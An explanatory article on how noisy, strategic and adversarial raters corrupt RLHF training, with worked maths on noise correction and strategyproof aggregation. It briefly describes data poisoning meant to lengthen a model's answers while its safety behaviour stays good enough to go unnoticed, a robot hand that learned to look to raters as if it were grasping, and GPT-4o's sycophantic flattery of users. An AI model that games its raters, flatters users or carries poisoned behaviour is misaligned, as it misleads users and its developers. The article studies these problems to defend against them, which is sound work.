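# Strategic, adversarial and noisy raters: three models of bad feedback in AI training

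## How ratings train a model, and what makes a rating bad

A large language model first learns to predict text. At that stage it tends to continue a question rather than answer it, so developers train it further on people's judgments of its outputs. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who judge the outputs are called raters. Most are paid workers at a developer or data company, and some are ordinary users who click a thumbs-up or choose between two replies.

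A rating may be bad because the rater is careless, misreports to pull the AI model towards what they want, or sets out to damage it. Statisticians have modelled careless raters, economists strategic ones, and security researchers adversarial ones. Each approach leads to a different defence.

### From a comparison to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps in this training. A developer first teaches a language model to follow instructions. The developer then collects people's preferences between the model's answers and trains a reward model on them. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. AI systems now also supply many of the preferences. The exact mix of human and AI preferences behind the newest models is unknown, though Lambert reports that leading laboratories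 still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

The data usually consists of comparisons. A rater sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one, because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, but its training used only which answer the rater preferred. The preferred answer may just be the less wrong of two wrong answers.

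To turn these marks into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a reward r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The chance is 50% if the rewards are equal and about 88% if A's reward is 2 points higher. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the chance.

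Training a reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual marks as probable as possible. Suppose the current scores put A 2 points above B, which gives a mark for A a probability of 0.88 and a mark for B a probability of 0.12. Each new mark moves the scores in proportion to the probability of the opposite mark, so a mark for B narrows the gap about seven times as much as a mark for A widens it. If 12% of the marks on this pair go to B, these changes cancel and the gap stays at 2. The formula therefore already allows for some marks for the worse answer, and one such mark is not evidence of a problem on its own.

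In the last step, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer subtracts a penalty from the score when the language model drifts from its starting version, since the reward model is accurate only on text that resembles what the raters saw.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the best possible solution to that last step, reward minus penalty, and solved it backwards for the reward:

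reward of an answer = β × log(its probability now / its probability at the start) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so the final term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The developer can put the remaining terms into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly on the comparisons. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and does so more strongly when the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order. A bad rating therefore has the same kind of effect under DPO as it has on a reward model.

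### Many raters, one set of scores

The formula contains one reward per answer, but the ratings come from many people, and a standard reward model does not take the rater's identity as an input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They proved that, given unlimited comparisons, pairs picked evenly at random and a reward model free to assign any score, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's probability of beating an alternative, averaged over the alternatives. Borda count is a well-known voting rule, so a developer who fits a reward model is in effect holding an election, even if unintentionally. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) extends the point to every method of learning from preferences, each of which implies some collective decision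 rule.

An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns many raters' reports into one result, such as a mean, a median or a fitted reward model.

The choice of rule matters even when every rater is careful and truthful. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions and is rated by its own customers. Most of them come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If, for illustration, four customers in five lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and the fifth gains 10, mentioning it benefits customers by 1.2 points on average. But answers that mention it lose 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. A better fitting procedure would not fix this in general, because the same paper proves that comparisons alone cannot always show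 which answer has the higher average benefit, since they don't record how much each rater cares.

Nobody in that story gave bad feedback, so if the outcome is objectionable, the fault lies in the choice of raters or in the rule for combining their ratings.

### The honest report

Bad feedback here means a rating that differs from the rater's own honest report, which is what they would say if they were careful, adequately informed and not trying to steer the result. This definition doesn't depend on what the majority thinks.

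Of the three conditions, carefulness is the easiest to imagine failing. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) list boredom, fading attention and time pressure as causes of simple mistakes, and add that paying raters per example rewards cutting corners. A rater's judgments may also change as the work goes on. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether such changes distort ratings systematically instead of averaging out.

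The condition about information is needed because diligent people can still get things wrong. In one case that Casper and colleagues cite, raters judged a simulated robotic hand from flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it. The raters were careful, but they would have given very different ratings with a second camera. How much information is "adequate" is a judgment call, and some outputs are hard to assess even with all the facts. In another study that the survey cites, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

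A more basic worry is that raters may have no real opinion to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they held no real opinion. When asked the same political question months later, many gave what amounted to a random reply. In the paper's experiments on two sets of ratings of AI outputs, dropping the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A consistent rater may also answer a different question from the one the developer had in mind, for example by reading "helpful" as "informative" when a colleague reads it as "emotionally supportive".

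This limits the idea of an honest report, but the idea is still useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably do have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. The idea is weaker for contested questions of value, where it is best treated as an idealisation.

### One mark, four reasons

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a winter hiking route. Answer A gives the route, mentions the avalanche risk and suggests taking a partner. Answer B gives the same route with no warning. Most raters think A is better, but one marks B as the better answer.

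- **A noisy rater** skimmed both answers at the end of a long shift and missed the warning. She had no aim in marking B, and after a night's sleep she would mark A.
- **A strategic rater** agrees that A is the better answer here, but he thinks assistants warn people far too often. He marks B to pull the trained model towards fewer warnings overall, which he sincerely believes would improve it.
- **An adversarial rater** also sees that A is better. She marks B because she wants the assistant to give dangerous advice, and she may be doing the same from several other accounts.
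- **A sincere dissenter** read both answers with care and thinks an adult who asks for a route should get one without a lecture. He would mark B even if nobody ever trained a model on his answer.

Unlike the first three, the dissenter gave his honest report. Whether a developer may still count his rating as an error is a separate dispute. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes label noise from ambiguity about preferences. In its example, people may want a cautious answer when safety is at stake but dislike the same answer in casual conversation.

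All four raters leave the same record of a prompt, two answers and a mark for B. A reward model trained on that record will change in the same way whichever rater produced it. To treat the raters differently, a developer needs either further evidence or an assumption about who is rating. That assumption has to specify what the rater wants, what they know, how much of the data they control, and whether they change their behaviour when the aggregation rule changes.

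| Rater | Wants | Knows | Controls | Reacts to a new rule? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy | Nothing in particular from the trained model | Too little, or fails to use it | Their own ratings | No |
| Strategic | A model closer to their sincere preferences | Their own preferences, and perhaps the rule and what others will report | Their own ratings | Yes, and reports honestly if lying stops paying |
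| Adversarial | A corrupted model | In the worst case, the rule, the defence and everyone else's ratings | A share of the data, perhaps through many accounts | Yes, by looking for another way to do damage |
| Sincere dissenter | To say what they think | Enough to judge | Their own ratings | No |

Researchers do not always distinguish strategic raters from adversarial ones. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a model learns. Its attacker wants the model to write longer answers, which cost more where providers charge by length, while its safety behaviour stays good enough that nobody notices. But to explain why a professional rater might misreport, the paper cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns voters who misstate their preferences to get an outcome they actually prefer. This explains why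 a strategic rater would misreport, but not why an attacker would want to raise other people's bills.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) explicitly distinguishes strategic rating from noise. A strategic rater has their own reward function and wants the final language model to score highly on it. The rater receives a fixed set of comparisons and may answer them as if they had a different reward function. The paper deliberately does not model the rater as flipping individual marks afterwards, because under the Bradley–Terry model even a truthful rater sometimes marks the worse answer as better, and a rater who changed such a mark might only be correcting a random error.

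The models also differ in how much of the data a bad rater controls. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' paper, a strategic rater is one of k people and can alter only their own ratings. The paper contrasts this with work on adversarial corruption, which assumes that an attacker can tamper with some fraction of all the data. Some versions of that work let the attacker only flip ratings, while others also let them change the material being compared. A rater's control also depends on how the feedback is collected. Casper and colleagues point out that raters who hold open-ended conversations with a model also choose the topics, which gives a malicious rater more influence over the data.

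The last column of the table probably matters most for anyone designing a defence. A developer can measure how often noisy raters make mistakes, switch to a new aggregation rule and expect roughly the same error rate. Strategic or adversarial raters may change how they rate as soon as they learn of the switch, making earlier measurements of their behaviour out of date.

### Nine raters on a scale from 0 to 10

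A small example makes these differences countable. Nine raters say how cautious an assistant should be. At 0 it answers everything without a warning, and at 10 it warns or refuses at the slightest risk. Their honest reports are

2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8

The reports add up to 45, so the mean is 5. The fifth of the nine, the median, is also 5.

Real training data would consist of comparisons, which are easy to derive from the raters' numbers if each rater prefers the answer closer to their own. When the nine raters compare an answer with caution 5 to one with caution 7, the five at 5 or below choose the first, and the raters at 7 and 8 choose the second. The two at 6 are indifferent. If they split, the first answer wins six of the nine marks, and the three against it are all honest. On this pair alone, the Bradley–Terry formula turns that two-thirds share into a reward gap of about 0.69.

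The reports are also symmetric around 5, so the mean and the median agree. A developer who knew that all nine reports were honest could use either rule to set the assistant's caution to 5. The choice matters when some reports may not be honest, because different rules protect against different people. Under a strategyproof rule, no rater can gain by misreporting. Under a rule with a high breakdown point, only a large share of corrupted reports can push the result to any value on the scale.

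## Careless and mistaken raters

Noisy raters are the easiest bad raters to model, and often the easiest to correct for, because they don't change their behavior when the aggregation rule changes. They are harder to correct for when they all make the same mistake, because it doesn't cancel out the way random slips by many people mostly do. Researchers mostly assume one of four noise models.

| Noise model | What it assumes | What more ratings do |
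| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform flips | Every mark has the same chance of pointing the wrong way | Recover the right order, if that chance is below one half |
| Rater-specific error | Each rater has their own error rates and errs independently of the others | Show who is reliable, if raters judge the same items |
| Pair-dependent error | Raters err more on some comparisons than on others | Recover the order within each pair, but perhaps not the overall ranking |
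| Shared error | Many raters err in the same direction for the same reason | Make the wrong answer look more certain |

### Uniform flips

The simplest model reverses each mark with the same probability η, the flip rate, whoever the rater is and whatever the comparison. Let P be the share of honest marks that go to answer A. After the flips, A keeps a fraction 1 − η of its own marks and gains a fraction η of B's:

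observed share = (1 − η)P + η(1 − P) = P + (1 − 2P)η

If 80% of honest marks favour A and the flip rate is 0.2, the developer sees 68%. Subtracting one half from both sides makes the pattern clearer:

observed share − 1/2 = (1 − 2η)(P − 1/2)

Flips shrink every preference's distance from an even split by the same factor, 0.6 here. The more popular answer stays ahead while the flip rate η is below one half. At one half, both answers are equally likely to be marked as better, and above it the order reverses. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *ROPO* that the best solution to ordinary DPO on flipped data has exactly these shrunken probabilities.

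The reward model's overall ranking also stays the same, because it follows Borda count, which averages these shares. If every share shrinks towards one half by the same factor, so does every average, and the order of the averages doesn't change.

The gaps between rewards do shrink. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a share of 80% corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39, and a share of 68% to a gap of 0.75. At a flip rate of 0.2, no answer can win more than 80% of the marks on average, so the learned gap never exceeds 1.39, even if the honest gap is 5 or 10. The penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't shrink along with the rewards, so the language model changes less than it would have with honest ratings.

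Independent errors also do little harm when raters give numbers. Suppose each of the nine raters on the caution scale adds a random error with a standard deviation of 3, which is large for a scale from 0 to 10 (ignoring the ends of the scale). The standard deviation of the mean's error is then only 3/√9 = 1, and with 900 raters it is 3/√900 = 0.1. A developer can therefore reduce this kind of error by collecting more ratings.

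### Correcting for a known flip rate

A developer who knows η can also run the shrinkage formula backwards:

P = (observed share − η) / (1 − 2η)

With a flip rate of 0.2, an observed share of 0.68 corrects to the original 0.8. The correction requires enough marks on each pair to measure a share. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) builds the same correction into the training loss, where it applies to one mark at a time.

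DPO's loss for a mark is the negative logarithm of the probability that the language model currently assigns to that mark. Let H be the loss on a rater's honest mark, and R the loss on the same mark reversed. The developer sees only the recorded mark, which is honest with probability 1 − η. On average, then:

loss on the recorded mark = (1 − η)H + ηR

loss on its reverse = (1 − η)R + ηH

These are two equations with two unknowns. Multiply the first line by 1 − η and the second by η, then subtract. The R terms cancel and (1 − 2η)H remains. Dividing by 1 − 2η gives the method that Chowdhury and colleagues call rDPO:

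corrected loss = [(1 − η) × loss on the recorded mark − η × loss on its reverse] / (1 − 2η)

The average of the corrected loss over the random flips is exactly H, the loss the developer would have computed from the honest mark. The corrected loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of H.

For example, if η = 0.2 and a language model gives the honest mark a probability of 0.8, then H is 0.22 and R is 1.61. The corrected loss is −0.24 if the recorded mark is honest and 2.07 if it is flipped. Since 80% of marks are honest, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.24) + 0.2 × 2.07 = 0.22, which equals H.

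Chowdhury and colleagues showed that the correction adds the same amount, η/(1 − 2η), to the weight of every mark in training, without identifying which marks are flipped. A flipped mark therefore pushes the model harder in the wrong direction, and the correction relies on honest marks outnumbering flipped ones. This makes training noisier. In the paper's analysis, rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as much data as DPO would need with clean marks, which is 2.8 times at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%.

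In the paper's main test, a small language model (GPT-2 Large) was trained to complete film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and the researchers reversed each preference with a probability of 40%. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary DPO had an average reward of 0.88, while rDPO reached 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean data. Label smoothing, a common alternative, scored 0.83. It adds a share of the reversed loss where rDPO subtracts it, which further shrinks preferences that the noise has already shrunk.

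Ordinary DPO's drop is probably due to the language model also fitting some of the individual errors in its 10,000 training pairs. The shrinkage formula, under which the right order is preserved, assumes unlimited data.

The test was also close to ideal for rDPO, because the researchers made the flips themselves and knew the rate. In practice a developer has to estimate the rate, for instance by trying several values and checking each on held-out data. If the true rate is 20% and the developer assumes 10%, the correction raises the observed 68% only to 72.5%, so some shrinkage remains. If the developer assumes 30%, the correction raises it to 95%, which turns a moderate preference into a near-certainty. The proof also requires the flips to be random, so it doesn't cover flips that somebody chooses.

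### Raters with their own error rates

In a model with a single flip rate, a diligent rater and a bored one are equally likely to make errors. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave each observer separate error rates. They considered patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody has the true answer to check them against.

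In their model, each rater has a table with the probability of each response for each possible true answer. A rater's error rate can therefore depend on the true answer. For example, a rater who checks outputs for danger might miss half of the dangerous ones but almost never flag a safe one.

The method has to estimate both the true answers and the raters' error rates, and each would be easy to work out if the other were known. The EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene called slow but sure, therefore alternates between them. The documentation for *DawidSkene*, the data-labelling company Toloka's implementation, describes the two steps. One estimates the probability of each true answer from the responses and the current error rates, and the other re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities. A developer can start from a majority vote and repeat the steps until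 the estimates settle.

It may seem impossible to grade raters without an answer key, but their patterns of agreement contain the information. Take three raters who choose between two answers, and suppose that their errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. Define a rater's skill as 2 × accuracy − 1, so that a coin-tosser has skill 0 and a perfect rater has skill 1. Two raters then agree with probability

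(1 + skill of one × skill of the other) / 2

If the first rater agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time, the pairwise products of their skills are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The first rater's skill squared is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so her skill is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. The other two have skills of 0.2 and accuracies of 60%.

Using these estimates can overturn a majority vote. If the 90% rater marks A and both 60% raters mark B, a majority vote picks B. But if A and B were equally likely at the start, the odds in favour of A are 9 × (2/3) × (2/3) = 4 to 1, so A has an 80% chance of being right.

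The calculation depends on strong assumptions. Several raters must judge the same items, since a dataset with one rating per pair has no agreement to measure. We also have to assume that raters are right more often than not, because three raters who were always wrong would agree as perfectly as three who were always right. Each item must have a single right answer, or the method will score a sincere dissenter as inaccurate. Finally, the raters' errors must be independent, because when two raters share a misconception, their agreement raises both of their estimated accuracies.

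### Errors on hard comparisons

People make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others, and neither of these models allows for that. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts mixed marks when two answers are close in reward, but two answers can differ greatly in quality and still be hard to compare, for example because both are long and the error is in one line of code.

This can damage the overall ranking even if most marks on every pair are right. Suppose honest raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 90% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. A wins an average of 75% of its comparisons and B wins 60%, so A ranks first. But if A is a dense technical answer that raters often misread, 40% of the marks on each of its comparisons might be flipped. Flipped marks move an answer's win rates towards 50%, which lowers the scores of good answers and raises those of bad ones. A's shares fall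 to 52% against B and 58% against C, so its average is now 55%, while B's is 64%. A still wins both of its comparisons, but a reward model fitted to this data would rank B first.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested errors of this kind on simulated robots. A program that knew the true scores compared pairs of movement clips, and the researchers reversed between 10% and 40% of its preferences. In some runs every preference was equally likely to be reversed, while in others they targeted pairs of clips that looked alike or that the reward model scored nearly equally. The robots learned with RIME, a method that is meant to detect wrong preferences by comparing them with the reward model's predictions. Its developers had tested it mainly on errors that were equally likely for every preference.

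On a running task with 30% of preferences reversed, uniform flips did less harm than flips of the pairs the reward model was least sure about, with the robot's final score averaging 473 against 182. On a walking task with 40% reversed, uniform flips did more harm than flips between the most similar clips, with an average score of 120 against 360. Li and colleagues suggest that a wrong preference between two similar clips does little damage because their true scores are usually close. Scores also varied widely across the five runs of each condition, so single comparisons deserve some caution.

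The researchers also compared RIME with three methods that have no explicit defence against noise. In 94% of cases on the running task, RIME did not perform best. A correction designed for one pattern of error may do worse than no correction when the pattern is different.

### Looking for the worst marks

A developer who doesn't want to assume a flip rate can look for individual marks that seem badly wrong. In 2024 Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, proposed a method called R3M, which assumes that most marks are fine and a few are outliers. It adds a separate correction δ for each mark to the Bradley–Terry formula:

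P(recorded mark) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of chosen answer − reward of rejected answer + δ)))

With a large enough δ, the formula can explain any mark without changing the rewards. To prevent it from explaining away everything, training charges a price λ for each unit of δ. The best δ for a given mark then has a simple formula:

δ = log(1/λ − 1) − (reward of chosen answer − reward of rejected answer), or zero if that is negative

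At λ = 0.5 the logarithm is zero, so a mark gets a correction only if the rater chose the answer with the lower current reward. If the chosen answer is 3 points behind, δ is 3, which cancels the gap. Ordinary training would give this mark a weight of 0.95, but R3M gives it 0.5. In general, R3M caps the weight of any mark at λ, which limits the influence of a suspicious mark without discarding it.

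Bukharin and colleagues proved that R3M can learn the true rewards if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the dataset, for example from 100 in 10,000 marks to 1,000 in a million. The proof allows outliers to be deliberate. But the condition fits ordinary carelessness poorly, because raters who slip 5% of the time will still do so in a dataset a hundred times larger.

The method still did fairly well in practice. On a dataset of dialogues, a Llama 2 model trained with R3M beat its starting version in 63.5% of comparisons, while one trained with ordinary DPO did so in 57.2%, though each figure has a margin of error of more than 3 points. The difference was smaller on a summarisation dataset, where R3M scored 62.3% and DPO 60.0%. An AI model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judged these comparisons.

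Bad marks are hard to find when honest raters disagree. In an example from Liang and colleagues, 30% of marks are flipped and honest raters prefer the better answer only 60% of the time. Ordinary DPO is then guaranteed to give an honest mark a lower loss than a flipped one only if the language model's probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their final values. A half-trained model is unlikely to be that close. Their method, ROPO, gives less weight to marks that the model strongly contradicts and repeatedly drops the marks with the highest loss. Its win rate fell by at most 4% when they flipped 40% of the marks.

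### How often raters are wrong

Estimates of noise in preference data vary widely. Liang and colleagues cite earlier studies that put it at 20% to 40%, for both human and AI judges. R3M corrected 1.2% of the labels in the dialogue dataset and 10.8% of those in the summarisation dataset. These figures don't really contradict each other, because R3M counts only labels surprising enough to outweigh the penalty λ, and a different penalty would give a different count. Claude 3 agreed less often with the labels that R3M had corrected, which suggests that many of them were real mistakes.

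Converting these numbers into agreement rates between raters requires an assumption. If all raters have the same honest opinion and each flips a fraction η of their marks, two raters agree with probability (1 − η)² + η². Flip rates of 20% and 40% would then mean agreement of 68% and 52%. But two careful raters drawn from a population that honestly splits 80 to 20 would also agree 68% of the time. An agreement rate of 68% is therefore consistent with either a fifth of marks being careless or no carelessness at all.

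Researchers can measure error directly only where they know the right answer. Li and colleagues did this for AI judges by asking three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images, to compare scenes from a simulator. When the task was to balance a pole, the smallest version was wrong 45.8% of the time and the largest 0.8%. On a robot football task, where the ball was sometimes almost hidden behind the goal, even the largest version was wrong 29.6% of the time. Developers rarely know the right answer to open-ended questions, so they often measure how much raters agree instead. High agreement suggests accuracy only if raters are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

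### Errors that raters share

Go back to the nine raters and suppose that a misleading instruction makes each of them report 1 point more caution than they honestly want. The reports become

3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9

The mean and the median are now both 6. With 900 raters and the same instruction, both would still be 6, and random errors would move the mean by only about 0.1, so the developer would be very confident in a wrong number. Comparisons don't help either, because the honest raters preferred caution 5 to caution 7 by six marks to three, and the biased reports turn that into a tie.

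Errors don't have to be identical to cause this problem. If each rater's error has a standard deviation of 3 and any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the mean's error for n raters is

3 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose each rater's error has a standard deviation of 3, and any two raters' errors have a correlation of just 0.1. The standard deviation of the average error is then 1.34 for nine raters and 0.95 for 900, and adding more raters can't bring it below about 0.949. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.1 for 900 raters.

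Raters can make the same error because they share a false belief about the AI system in training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A careful, sincere rater who wrongly expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the short road. The car may learn from that preference to take the cliff road, then fall off because it drives imperfectly.

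The paper tested the consequences with simulated raters in a small grid world with a cliff. An agent that always acted as intended scored 7.92 on average when raters judged its ability correctly, and 3.49 when they thought it moved at random 10% of the time. Overestimating the agent lowered the score less. An agent that moved at random 30% of the time scored −3.70 when raters knew this and −4.07 when they thought it flawless. An agent that moved at random 10% of the time even did better with raters who thought it flawless than with raters who knew the truth.

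Dandekar and colleagues also tested human raters. Some first watched a video of a self-driving car driving well, and others watched it crash. Participants then compared pairs of clips, one faster and one more cautious, all showing legal driving. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from a third group that had seen no video. The analysis included 46 people per group, out of 259 recruited, and only the answers they gave with extremely high confidence. So the study is decent evidence that one video can push many raters in the same direction, but it doesn't show that the effect is large or that it would produce a worse car.

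In a much larger case, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

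ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so OpenAI had plenty of ratings. The company wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. If many users share that bias, collecting more ratings only measures it more precisely. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On this reading, a thumbs-up may have been an accurate record of how an answer felt in the moment, and wrong only as a measure of whether the user would still be glad of the answer a month later.

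The episode is limited evidence about ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The company thought each change had looked beneficial on its own but that the combination may have caused the trouble. It published no experiment that removed only the thumbs data.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But those users probably shared the tastes of the people whose clicks had helped train the model, so the test was likely to repeat the error instead of catching it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were few and had no numbers to set against the user data, and OpenAI released the update anyway. It has since said that it will block a launch because of such judgments even when the user tests look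 good.

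## Raters who misreport to get what they sincerely want

A user who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering answer may just be recording that they liked it, whereas a strategic rater chooses the click for its effect on the trained model. That effect depends on the rule for aggregating ratings, so a developer can try to choose a rule under which raters gain nothing by lying.

### The most useful report

The usual model of a strategic rater has two parts. The first is a utility function u, which gives every model that training could produce a number, higher for models the rater likes better. The second is an assumption about behaviour, namely that the rater makes the report that leads to the highest utility. Economists call this report a best response:

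best response = the report m that maximises u(the model that the rule produces from m and the other raters' reports)

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can get a better outcome by misreporting, whatever the others report. Raters then have no reason to guess what anyone else will report.

On the caution scale, the nine raters want 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8, and both the mean and the median are 5. Suppose the rater at 8 wants the assistant's caution to be as close to 8 as possible. If the developer uses the mean, she would have to report 35 to bring it to 8, so her best option is to report 10, the top of the scale, which moves the mean from 5 to 5.22. If the developer uses the median, reporting 10 gains her nothing, because the fifth of the nine reports is still 5.

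If the four raters above 5 all respond strategically to the mean and the other five stay honest, the mean is 6. The raters at 7 and 8 report 10, while the two at 6 report about 8, because higher reports would push the mean above 6.

If all the raters lie, their lies can cancel out, but they don't always. Suppose six raters want 6 and three want 3, so the honest mean is 5. The three report 0 to pull the mean down, the six report 9 to bring it back up, and the mean becomes 6. A developer who chose the mean to give the minority some influence then gets exactly what the majority wanted.

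### Why the median rewards honesty

Under the median, the rater at 8 would like a result above 5. If she reports 5 or more, she stays in the upper part of the list and the fifth report, which is the median, remains 5. Reporting below 5 can only lower the median. If she reported 3, it would be 4. The same argument works in reverse for raters who want less than 5, and the rater at 5 already has his favourite result. The argument holds even if the other eight reports are dishonest.

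Groups can't gain either. To raise the median, at least one rater who wants 5 or less would have to report more than 5, and that rater would be worse off.

The argument requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each rater has one favourite point on the scale and likes a result less the further it is from that point in either direction. A rater can dislike a result that is too high more than one that is too low by the same amount, or the reverse. The classic analysis is the economist Hervé Moulin's 1980 paper *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness*.

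Some raters might not fit this condition. Suppose the rater at 8 now wants full caution, at 10, but thinks half-hearted warnings are worse than none, so she would rather have 4 than 5. An honest report of 10 gives a median of 5, but a report of 0 lowers it to 4, so she gains by lying even under the median.

### Lying through comparisons

Raters usually compare answers instead of choosing a number, and comparisons allow another kind of lie. A fitted reward model ranks answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each answer wins. Suppose five raters compare answers A, B and C. Three think A is best, two think B is best, and all five put C last. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 100% with C, averaging 80%. B averages 70%, so A ranks first.

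The two raters who favour B can change this by marking C above A, although they think C is the worst. A's average drops to 60%, and B ranks first with 70%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* recommends rules that are harder to manipulate in this way, including Condorcet-consistent ones, which choose any answer that beats every other head to head. Such a rule would still choose A here, because A beats B and C by three marks to two.

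Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse lying by raters for reward models in general. In their set-up, each of k raters compares n pairs of answers. A rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, such as its accuracy or length. The developer knows the features but has to learn each rater's weights. A rater's utility is the average reward of the final model's answers, calculated with that rater's true weights.

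A strategic rater lies by marking answers as a person with different weights would, so her marks are still random. For example, if her true reward gap between two answers is 1, she picks the one she prefers 73% of the time when she is honest. If she acts as if the gap were 3, she picks it 95% of the time. This makes her preference look stronger than it is, an effect random flips can't have because they only make preferences look weaker.

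A training method is strategyproof in this sense if a rater can't raise their utility, averaged over the random marks, by marking by false weights instead of their true ones, whatever data the other raters supply. The method is ε-strategyproof if lying can raise a rater's average utility by at most ε.

Common ways of combining several raters' rewards fail this test. One of the paper's examples has two raters and two features, which we can call detail and clarity. The first rater cares only about detail and the second only about clarity.

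| | Detail | Clarity | True total reward | Total if the first rater lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, a method that maximises the total picks A, which gives the first rater 0.5. If she instead pretends to dislike clarity as much as she likes detail, A's apparent total falls by 0.5, the method picks B, and she gets 0.75. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that tries to help whichever rater is worst off. A rater can make herself look worst off by pretending to dislike an answer.

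A rater can do much more damage by exaggerating a feature that nobody cares about. In the paper's example, with illustrative numbers, four raters care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.25, and a fifth cares only about humour, with a weight of 1, the largest the method allows. Answer A scores 0.99 for accuracy and has no humour. Answer B is inaccurate and scores only 0.1 for humour, but it scores 0.995 for bullet points, which nobody cares about.

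If all five raters are honest, A wins by 0.99 to 0.1. But the fifth rater gets nothing from A, so she rates answers as if she cared only about bullet points. B then appears to be worth 0.995, just above A, so the method picks it. She gains 0.1, while the group's true total falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Reducing the humour in B can bring the group's loss arbitrarily close to 100%.

This is a worst case that the researchers built on purpose. It requires an irrelevant feature that happens to correlate with what the misreporting rater wants, and other raters whose preferences are weak enough for one exaggerated preference to outweigh them.

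### What guaranteed honesty can cost

A developer might respond by using only strategyproof methods, but this can greatly reduce welfare, meaning the raters' average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, every strategyproof method for k raters has some case in which it achieves no more than about 1/k of the best possible welfare (about 20% with five raters).

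The proof treats training as an election. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, every strategyproof rule without a lottery is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favourite however the others vote.

If raters can rank several possible answers to a single prompt in any order, a strategyproof training method must behave like a strategyproof voting rule. It must either always follow the same rater's ranking or only ever choose between the same two answers.

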